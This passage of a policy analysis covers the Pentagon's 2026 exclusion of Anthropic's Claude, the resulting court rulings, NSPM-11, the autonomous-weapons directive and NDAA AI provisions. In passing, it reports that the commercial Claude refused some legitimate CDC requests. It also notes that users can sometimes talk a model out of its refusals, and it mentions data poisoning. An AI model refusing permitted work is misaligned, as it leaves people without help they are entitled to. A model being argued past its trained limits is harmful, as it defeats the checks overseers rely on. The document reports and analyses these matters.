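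| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful |
| Free speech claim | The government retaliated against Anthropic | Anthropic's speech did not cause the exclusion |

Lin had already granted a preliminary injunction in March, according to Parloff, who covered the California case for the legal site Lawfare. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military AI during a war.

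In her final judgment, Lin relied on undisputed evidence about how the military runs Claude. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot open, change or shut down that copy. Each new version is a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

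In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority considered the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had sometimes stopped government users from completing a task. Judge Katsas held that training in such restrictions could count as manipulating a product so as to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion's test, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas added that freezing one safe version would not help, because the military needs new ones. The court also accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

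One of the refusals the government cited most came in 2025, when the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that a trained-in limit can obstruct legitimate government work, which is the majority's best factual point, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct a military operation on purpose.

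Henderson, dissenting, thought the majority had misread the statute. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious code, so Henderson read it to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading turns ordinary licence terms into potential security threats. CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, but Henderson had made much the same objection.

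The two laws differ enough that both courts could be right about them, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Katsas's argument, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, rests on timing. The Pentagon kept giving Anthropic work during the years it campaigned for AI safety, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term.

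That timeline makes it likely that the refusal led to the designation. But the refusal doesn't explain why Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press as a reason for calling it dangerous, or why Hegseth forbade contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, fits those facts better. Perhaps the refusal caused the break and the criticism made the punishment harsher.

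### Since the rulings

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin held that Hegseth's wider order to contractors exceeded his authority and that Trump's order to all agencies was part of the unlawful retaliation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

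The removal took longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had ordered, which ended at the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched "months ago". Michael conceded that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind.

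Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

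### What the other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By September, Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, both recent additions to GenAI.mil.

Hegseth's January memo requires the "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract, so a company that has signed one since then has presumably accepted it. The company may still provide safeguards. The OpenAI agreement, for example, reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this "safety theater", but Amodei was not a neutral judge, being the head of a rival that had just lost the business.

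The two approaches differ in who decides a disputed case. Under Anthropic's terms, a plan to let Claude choose and strike targets would have breached the contract even if every government lawyer approved it. Under an "any lawful use" term, the government's lawyers decide, and a vendor's technical safeguards work only as far as the customer accepts them.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, which are among Anthropic's replacements, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, writing in a personal capacity. Google risked only lost business when it left Project Maven in 2018, but Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic must now accept the secretary's terms or risk a designation of its own. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will become more careful about airing disputes with the department. If so, the next dispute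 over a safety limit may take place in private.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, after the D.C. Circuit heard argument and before it ruled, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, and it replaces the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject. Several of its clauses concern vendors.

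In section 2(c), Trump orders agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause covers what a company is able to do, so a promise never to use a remote off switch would not satisfy it. According to Lin's findings, Anthropic had no such switch. It is unclear whether a refusal that a company trains into its model counts as a capability to "prevent use". The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about the 2018 law suggests an official could argue that it does.

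Part of section 2(c) is a useful safety rule because it would require at least one official to approve an update like the one that made the hypothetical drone an autonomous weapon. But the clause does not require the official to tell a weapons lawyer, and it could slow a company that wants to fix a dangerous fault.

Section 3(b) sets the penalty. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. They can do so for default, which means the contractor failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontractors, and Claude had reached the Pentagon partly through subcontracting. Trump did not define a pattern of conduct, and refusing to sign one clause would not obviously count as repeated conduct, but a cautious company will probably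 avoid the risk.

The same section lets an agency head grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, such as for urgent operations or testing. The agency head must personally report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The clause does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public, so they might never learn that an agency was still using a blacklisted company's model.

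Section 4(a) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt the best models from several vendors. This is sensible, since a military that depends on one company is exposed to that company's outages, mistakes and price rises, and to the limits it sets on principle. Buying from several vendors also weakens each one's bargaining position, because a customer with three models already installed can quickly drop one.

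Section 5(f) set the same deadline for standard methods of testing and verifying AI for national security. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence must submit the methods to two White House officials for review before any publication. Good methods could address Amodei's first objection, since a test can measure whether Claude reliably tells a tank from a tractor. But section 5(f) doesn't require a system to reach a minimum score before use, and it gives nobody the power to stop one that does badly.

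Section 2(d) forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which is close to Anthropic's other limit but doesn't go beyond the law. If Amodei is right that the law has fallen behind the technology, the clause leaves that gap open. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that agencies will turn the policies into contract requirements. Citizens could not sue over a breach of the memorandum, because Trump specified that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

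### Should a vendor set limits on force?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation rests on a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate a defence secretary or cut off money, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier of software, engines and ammunition attached its own moral conditions, commanders would have to plan around dozens of different sets of rules, and a company with worse judgment than Anthropic's could insist on its conditions too.

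The argument from democracy gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject a vendor's terms and buy elsewhere. Nobody in the litigation denies that the Pentagon may do so, and Anthropic offered to help it switch vendors. But the argument is weak support for the designation. A company that declines to sell for a particular purpose isn't commanding troops, and a government that can punish the refusal has gained a power over private firms that the argument doesn't justify.

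The argument also treats the defence secretary as the whole elected government. Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" term by memo, and Congress, which is elected too, had not voted for it.

Anthropic argues that contract limits fill a gap the law leaves open. Surveillance is the better example. Suppose an agency lawfully holds fifty million records of people's movements, purchases and messages. Human analysts could read only a tiny share, so the shortage of staff protected the privacy of everyone whose records went unread. A language model could read them all and profile each person without the agency collecting any new records. Legislators who wrote the rules with human analysts in mind never decided whether to allow that.

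The gap is narrower for autonomous weapons, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks and the Pentagon has a directive on the subject. But a commander can't determine from either whether a general-purpose language model is reliable enough to aim a missile. Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, and manufacturers commonly warn against uses their products can't handle.

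Still, a contract is an odd way to fill a gap in public law, because it covers only one company's product and the two parties can change it in private. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its earlier restrictions during the negotiations. Where legislators left a gap on purpose, a company that closes it is overruling them. The argument therefore supports a statute more strongly than a usage policy, and members of Congress have since written bills on these uses. Until a bill passes, a vendor's refusal can at least delay a use and make officials defend it. Anthropic's refusal did so for the uses covered by both of its limits, with considerable harm to the company.

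### What the contract could enforce

If a classified unit had used Claude Gov in 2025 to compile profiles of thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have had no log to check, because it could not see prompts or risk scores. It might have found out from a contractor, as it apparently did about the operation in January, or from a press leak. But a contractor with clearance would not necessarily have been able to tell it what had happened, and asking could have looked hostile. Michael later cited such a question as evidence of risk.

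Even with proof, the company's options would have been poor. It could not switch off the deployed model. It could sue, over facts that the government might refuse to disclose, or decline to supply the next version. Threatening to withhold the next version has some force because models go out of date within months, but it would have worried the Pentagon much more in 2025, when its classified systems relied on Claude alone, than it would today. A company that runs a service on its own computers is in a stronger position because it can restrict access, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit.

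The usage policy still had some value. Most officials try to obey contracts, and a written ban gives a lawyer or analyst inside the department something to cite when a colleague proposes a forbidden use. But the ban's effect depends on the customer's good faith, and ends once the customer wants a forbidden use enough to change suppliers.

Training is the only limit that stays with the model after delivery. The limit that existed only on paper was easy to evade, but if Claude is trained to refuse to select targets, it also refuses in a classified room, whether or not Anthropic is watching. However, users can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal, and a model can't always tell a forbidden task from a permitted one that looks the same, such as an exercise. The D.C. Circuit majority also counted this kind of restriction as grounds for exclusion, so the limit that Anthropic could make effective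 became a legal liability.

A vendor has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Anthropic used that leverage, but the Pentagon overcame it within seven months by buying from Anthropic's competitors. A limit would last longer if it still applied when the Pentagon changed vendors. Claude Gov already produced a risk score for every prompt, on systems the government controlled. Congress could require every supplier's model to keep such a record, and require the Pentagon to show it to the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who can read classified files. The company still wouldn't see the record, but someone outside the unit using the model would.

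## Directive 3000.09: the Pentagon's approval process for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons apply whichever company supplies the software. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve some of these weapons before the department formally develops them, and again before troops receive them. Deputy Secretary Ash Carter issued the first version in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects the commander did not intend to hit.

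On 25 January 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced Carter's version with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new text accounted for advances in AI, set up a working group to support the reviews and clarified what each office must do. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

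### The rewrite due in September 2026

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. By early December the press had not reported a new version. The Pentagon could have issued one quietly, since the defence secretary must explain any change to the congressional defence committees within 30 days but need not announce it publicly. The 2023 version remains the best public guide to the process.

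Officials have revealed little about what they plan to change. In June a Pentagon official gave a statement to the Washington news site NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official said that the department keeps a human "in the loop for critical operational decisions" and has always done so under the directive "when using autonomous capabilities".

The claim that the directive keeps a human in the loop is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, which is that a weapon can attack only targets a person has selected. The directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack targets no person has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not ban developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The official who made the claim may have meant only that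 people remain responsible for what their weapons do.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains this judgment as human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not as manual control.

Suppose a commander learns that enemy tanks are crossing an empty stretch of desert, and sends ten drones to destroy any tank they find in a five-kilometre square during the next 20 minutes. Nobody approves each shot, but the commander has decided what the drones may attack, where and for how long, and knows that no civilians are nearby. That could satisfy the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The same order over a city might not, because the commander could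 not know what else the drones would find there.

The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see what state the weapon is in, and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Anyone who orders or operates it must follow the laws of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. A drone could meet all these requirements with no radio link during the attack, as long as it stops by itself when it reaches its time or area limits.

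The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper called it "a flexible term" and argued that the right level of judgment varies between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. Flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew under attack from a dozen missiles has no time to approve each interception. A rule that required approval would leave the ship open to attack.

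The drawback is that nobody can point to a design that plainly fails the test. A different phrase probably wouldn't help. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds "meaningful human control", which many campaigners prefer, just as ambiguous. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on who applies it to a given weapon and what evidence they see.

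### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, or systems that are not weapons, such as unarmed vehicles. Maven, which helps commanders choose targets but does not fire at them, probably falls outside the directive, so software could influence thousands of strikes without going through the approval process. According to Just Security, it is also unclear how the directive would treat AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

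All the weapons the directive covers need testing and legal review. Senior approval is an additional requirement for autonomous weapons, with these exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, if they have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attack;
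- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

"Supervised" means that an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only when the targets are equipment, so an autonomous weapon meant to select people as targets needs senior approval unless the deputy secretary waives the requirement.

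Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends partly on what counts as selecting a target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon attack the group's members, but may not select a whole class, such as every tank of one model. The hypothetical drone that began to attack the nearest vehicle of the same type would therefore have become autonomous under American rules. An army that followed the directive would need senior approval before formally developing the new software and again before fielding it.

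Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. The cautious answer is no, because unless the drones can distinguish those tanks from others of the same model, they are in effect attacking a class of target.

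The military services initially decide which weapons to submit for approval. Pentagon buying rules must require them to document any exemption before formal development and again before fielding. The working group, which includes lawyers and testers, can advise on whether a weapon needs approval, but only if a service asks. The directive does not name anyone outside the service who must check a claimed exemption. A program manager in a hurry therefore has a reason to call a weapon semi-autonomous, and may need to persuade only people within the service.

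### The Altius drone: how one button changes the review

Just Security uses two drones made by the American defence company Anduril, the Altius 600 and 700, to show how much depends on the operator's role. With Anduril's Lattice software, the drones can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups under one person's command. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described less autonomy, with the drone finding a possible target and the operator deciding whether it attacks.

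If the operator only supervised the Altius, it would be an autonomous weapon. The exemptions for supervised weapons would not apply, because they cover defence and the Altius seeks out enemy targets. It would need three approvals before formal development and three more before fielding. If the operator has to approve each attack, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs none of these approvals. The airframe, sensors and most of the software could be identical in both cases.

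The Altius is clearly exempt if it has no setting that allows it to attack without consent, but less clearly so if the setting exists and only a unit's standing orders forbid its use. The directive requires senior approval for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but exempts weapons without any mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. A lawyer could argue that a mode nobody plans to use is not intended, or that building the mode suggests someone meant it to be used. The stricter reading, which would require senior approval, seems wiser because troops would have a strong reason to turn the setting on if the enemy were jamming their radio links. Just Security does not report which way the Pentagon classified the drone.

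The directive also forbids combatant commanders from letting their forces use an exempt weapon as an autonomous one, or modify it into one, without specific approval. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, as the dispute over the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone suggests. Its maker, STM, states that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which STM disputes.

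### The two reviews

The first review takes place before formal development. For a major program, development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. For a smaller program, it begins after a preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon at this review.

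Three officials must again approve the weapon before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research under secretary. Giving troops a prototype for operational use counts as fielding, but tests, exercises and experiments do not.

The table summarises the main points that the U.S. Department of Defense expects these officials to verify.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
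|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and doctrine |
| Limits on attacks | The design respects the intended time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failure | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes in data, use and surroundings |
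| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Test results, and proof that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The first review relies largely on designs and plans. Officials can change a weapon cheaply at that stage, but they can't yet know how it will behave. By the second review they have test results, but the Pentagon has spent much of the money and commanders may be waiting for delivery. The fielding list has no separate item on risks to bystanders, so it is mainly up to the lawyer and the testers to assess them at the second review.

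The directive sets no pass mark for either review. Testing must meet a standard that matches the harm a mistaken attack could do, and the glossary defines minimising failure as reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". If a drone picked the right vehicle 19 times in 20, officials could approve it for open desert and refuse it for a border town, or approve it for both, without breaking the directive.

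As under secretary for research, Emil Michael is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which could define "acceptable" in numbers. He also votes in the first review and runs the AI office that took over Maven, so he has reasons to want thresholds that new weapons can meet.

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. Smaller software changes need only tests to confirm that the safety features still work. This distinction is especially important for AI because engineers may retrain a model every few weeks. The directive leaves it to officials to judge when a series of small updates has produced a substantially different weapon.

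### Waivers for urgent military need

Any of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver from the deputy secretary in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define the phrase or set an end date for waivers. A single waiver could remove both rounds of approval and the evidence required for each.

A waiver would leave in force the duties to test the weapon, complete a legal review and design for human judgment, which are in other parts of the directive. Testers would still have to run trials of the drone and a lawyer would still have to write an opinion, but no senior official would have to read their work before troops received the drone.

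Steve Feinberg now holds this power and might be receptive to a request for a waiver, because he ruled out new layers of review when he reformed military requirements. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of each waiver.

### How often officials have used the process

Outsiders can't tell how many weapons have gone through senior review. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Neither DefenseScoop nor the Congressional Research Service gives a figure for reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers. The defence committees are due to receive annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029.

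Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security knew of no reports that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but it also knew of no direct official denial. The Pentagon is not publicly known to run Claude or any other frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

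Even a published count of reviewed weapons would be hard to interpret. If only two weapons had ever gone through review, the services might have kept an operator's button on their drones to stay exempt. That could mean the directive was working, since a person would still choose each target, or that the services were using the exemption for weapons that ought to be reviewed. An outsider would need the written records of exemptions to tell which.

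Better evidence exists on whether AI projects follow the department's principles for responsible AI, which the directive makes compulsory for weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools that identify targets.

According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible AI guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and NPR doesn't report whether any of the ten officials' projects needed senior approval under the directive. But an autonomous weapon must have monitoring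 in place before it can pass the second review, so a program whose managers don't know whether it will be monitored would not be ready for that review.

Few people are available to help such managers. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The department accepted the GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October.

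### Does the review slow the military down?

Hegseth made a general case for speed in a speech at SpaceX in January. He called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable and argued that moving too slowly endangers the country more than "imperfect alignment" does.

Getting the directive's six approvals takes time, especially from officials with many other duties. An enemy who introduces new decoys can make a drone's software obsolete in weeks, and a substantially different replacement has to go through both reviews. Rivals may deploy their own autonomous weapons in the meantime. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence has described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on military AI can be out of date within six months because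 the technology moves so fast.

Still, Hegseth did not cite a weapon that the senior review had delayed, and without figures on how long reviews take, outsiders cannot check whether they are the bottleneck. Pentagon approvals can be slow for other reasons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the department's historically slow approvals for weapons that destroy drones. Many of those weapons would be exempt from senior review because they defend bases and crewed vehicles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also already waive the review in an emergency.

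The process also has features that were missing when the Pentagon adopted Maven. No under secretary can approve an autonomous weapon alone, whereas Michael's office both fields and authorises Maven. The working group includes a representative of the independent operational tester, whom Bob Work left off Maven's steering group. The officials can refuse a weapon before full development starts, and a service can't avoid the fielding review by calling its weapon a prototype. On paper, this makes the directive the strongest internal check on American military AI described so far.

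But all the officials involved work for the same department. The deputy secretary can waive their reviews or reissue the whole directive, as Hicks did. A defence secretary who wanted a weapon badly enough could probably get it past a reluctant under secretary. Refusals are also secret, so the officials can't count on public support if a superior overrules them.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for faults that endanger American troops, who will complain if a drone turns back on them, but less so for faults that mainly kill foreign civilians, which commanders may learn of late or not at all. Horowitz also saw an opening for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law, and the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 contains provisions on this.

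### Senator Gallego's questions

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, a week after Trump ordered the rewrite. Gallego (2026) argued that 90 days might be too short to analyse the risks, and warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. His six questions concerned:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from AI targeting recommendations;
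- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might exploit such incidents to cost the United States its bases or overflight rights abroad;
- how it would balance speed against the risk that enemies manipulate the weapons to cause such harm;
- what protects civilians in countries that host American forces;
- whether and how often it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory;
- which staff work on preventing civilian harm, in particular at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for autonomous weapons.

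Gallego mostly appealed to the military's own interests. An enemy who tricked a hastily fielded drone into killing villagers near an American base might get the base closed, so even a planner concerned only with military advantage has a reason to test the drone properly. Gallego's office requested answers by 26 June. Shortly after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS he had heard nothing. It is unclear whether Hegseth has replied since.

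None of the six questions deals directly with who must approve a weapon, which weapons are exempt or when the deputy secretary may grant a waiver. The Pentagon could revise the directive to weaken the approval process considerably without changing its language on human judgment, for example by letting each service approve its own weapons or exempting drones delivered with their autonomous mode switched off.

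## The US defence policy bills for fiscal 2026 and 2027: what Congress can require

Congress can put the rules in Directive 3000.09 into a statute, which the Pentagon would have no power to rewrite. It would usually do this through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending, while separate appropriations laws provide the money. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act, the 65th consecutive annual NDAA, on 18 December 2025, according to Goss in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. Few other bills are as likely to pass, so members try to attach all sorts of measures to it. Gold (2026) reported one such attempt in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

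### From a senator's bill to a law

On 8 June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced a bill on how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons and other AI. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* page, which tracks bills, lists no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee that day.

Two days later the committee finished its draft of the whole fiscal 2027 NDAA. The Republican majority had accepted much of the Coons-Reed wording into the base draft, together with large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The two parties' staff had probably settled most of the AI text beforehand, because two days is very little time to negotiate weapons policy. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, and Coons has the same rank on the subcommittee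 that writes the defence spending bill. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also introduced bills on military AI within a few weeks, but the committee's text follows Coons and Reed most closely.

Each full chamber normally votes next. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, which *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes as a largely party-line vote. The Senate has not debated its version. An attempt to bring it to the floor failed with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because the Senate usually needs 60 votes to proceed. In September the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, pointed out that the Senate could negotiate with the House using only the committee's draft. Most senators would then never have had a separate vote on the autonomous weapons rules.

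Leaders of the two armed services committees then merge the versions, mostly in private. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its lobbying letter, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), only to the chairman and senior Democrat of each committee. Reed is one of these four, which improves the odds for his own provisions. But negotiators also drop provisions at this stage, as they did with a measure to override state AI laws shortly before the fiscal 2026 act passed.

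The last steps in passing a defence policy bill can be very quick. Negotiators released the 3,086-page compromise bill for fiscal 2026 on Sunday 7 December 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *Defense Spending Tops $900 Billion in Compromise 2026 NDAA* (2025). The House passed it that week, the Senate passed it on 17 December, and Trump signed it the next day, which gave outsiders eleven days to find an AI provision, read its final wording and object.

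As of early December 2026, negotiators had not published a compromise bill for fiscal 2027, so its provisions are still drafts and their wording could change. In mid-October, Congress was still considering two texts, the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's draft, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Members were still trying to change the bill on 12 November, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no documents later than the House floor debate.

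### What the fiscal 2026 act already requires

*The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. Many push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. Four are the most relevant to safety.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Create a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, then assess its major AI systems | Team by 1 June 2026; framework by 1 June 2027; assessments by 1 January 2028 |
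| 1535 | Create an AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for advanced AI | Committee by 1 April 2026; report to Congress by 31 January 2027 |
| 1513 | Write security rules for AI systems and apply them to contractors | Progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 |
| 1061 | Notify the defence committees of each waiver of the autonomous weapons directive | Within 30 days of the waiver |

Under section 1533, the framework must cover performance standards, testing and compliance with ethical principles, but Congress did not set a minimum score for any of them. The law also leaves terms such as "governance structures" undefined, which, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, will make it hard for Congress to judge progress. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team. Since March 2026 that officer's department has also run Maven, its largest product, so the department will help set the standard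 for a system it runs.

The law requires assessments only of "major" systems, those with at least 500 users in the department each year, and excludes systems used purely for research or testing. Maven, with over 100,000 users, qualifies, but a targeting tool that 60 special operations analysts use every night would not, although its mistakes could kill just as many people. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that the department's most powerful systems may have very few users.

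The deadlines are also late. Hegseth wants the military to use new commercial models within 30 days of release, but the assessments are not due until two years after the act became law. By then vendors will have replaced most of the models the team studied when it wrote the framework.

The Steering Committee has a larger subject and fewer resources. Its report must include a policy for adopting and controlling advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), and a forecast of what America's adversaries will do with the technology. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, but Congress gave it no staff or budget and requires it to meet only once a quarter. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who will write an acceptable report and postpone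 the hard disagreements. The committee will continue until the end of 2027, but no report is due after January.

Section 1513 deals with threats such as insiders, tampering, and data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the examples that a model learns from. The Pentagon must write the resulting practices into its contract rules "or take other similar action", which gives it wide discretion. It must also weigh the security benefits against how much the practices would slow AI down. Given Hegseth's view that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment, the Pentagon will probably give more weight to speed. Even a strict version would protect a drone's software from sabotage but would not improve its ability to tell a tank from a farm truck.

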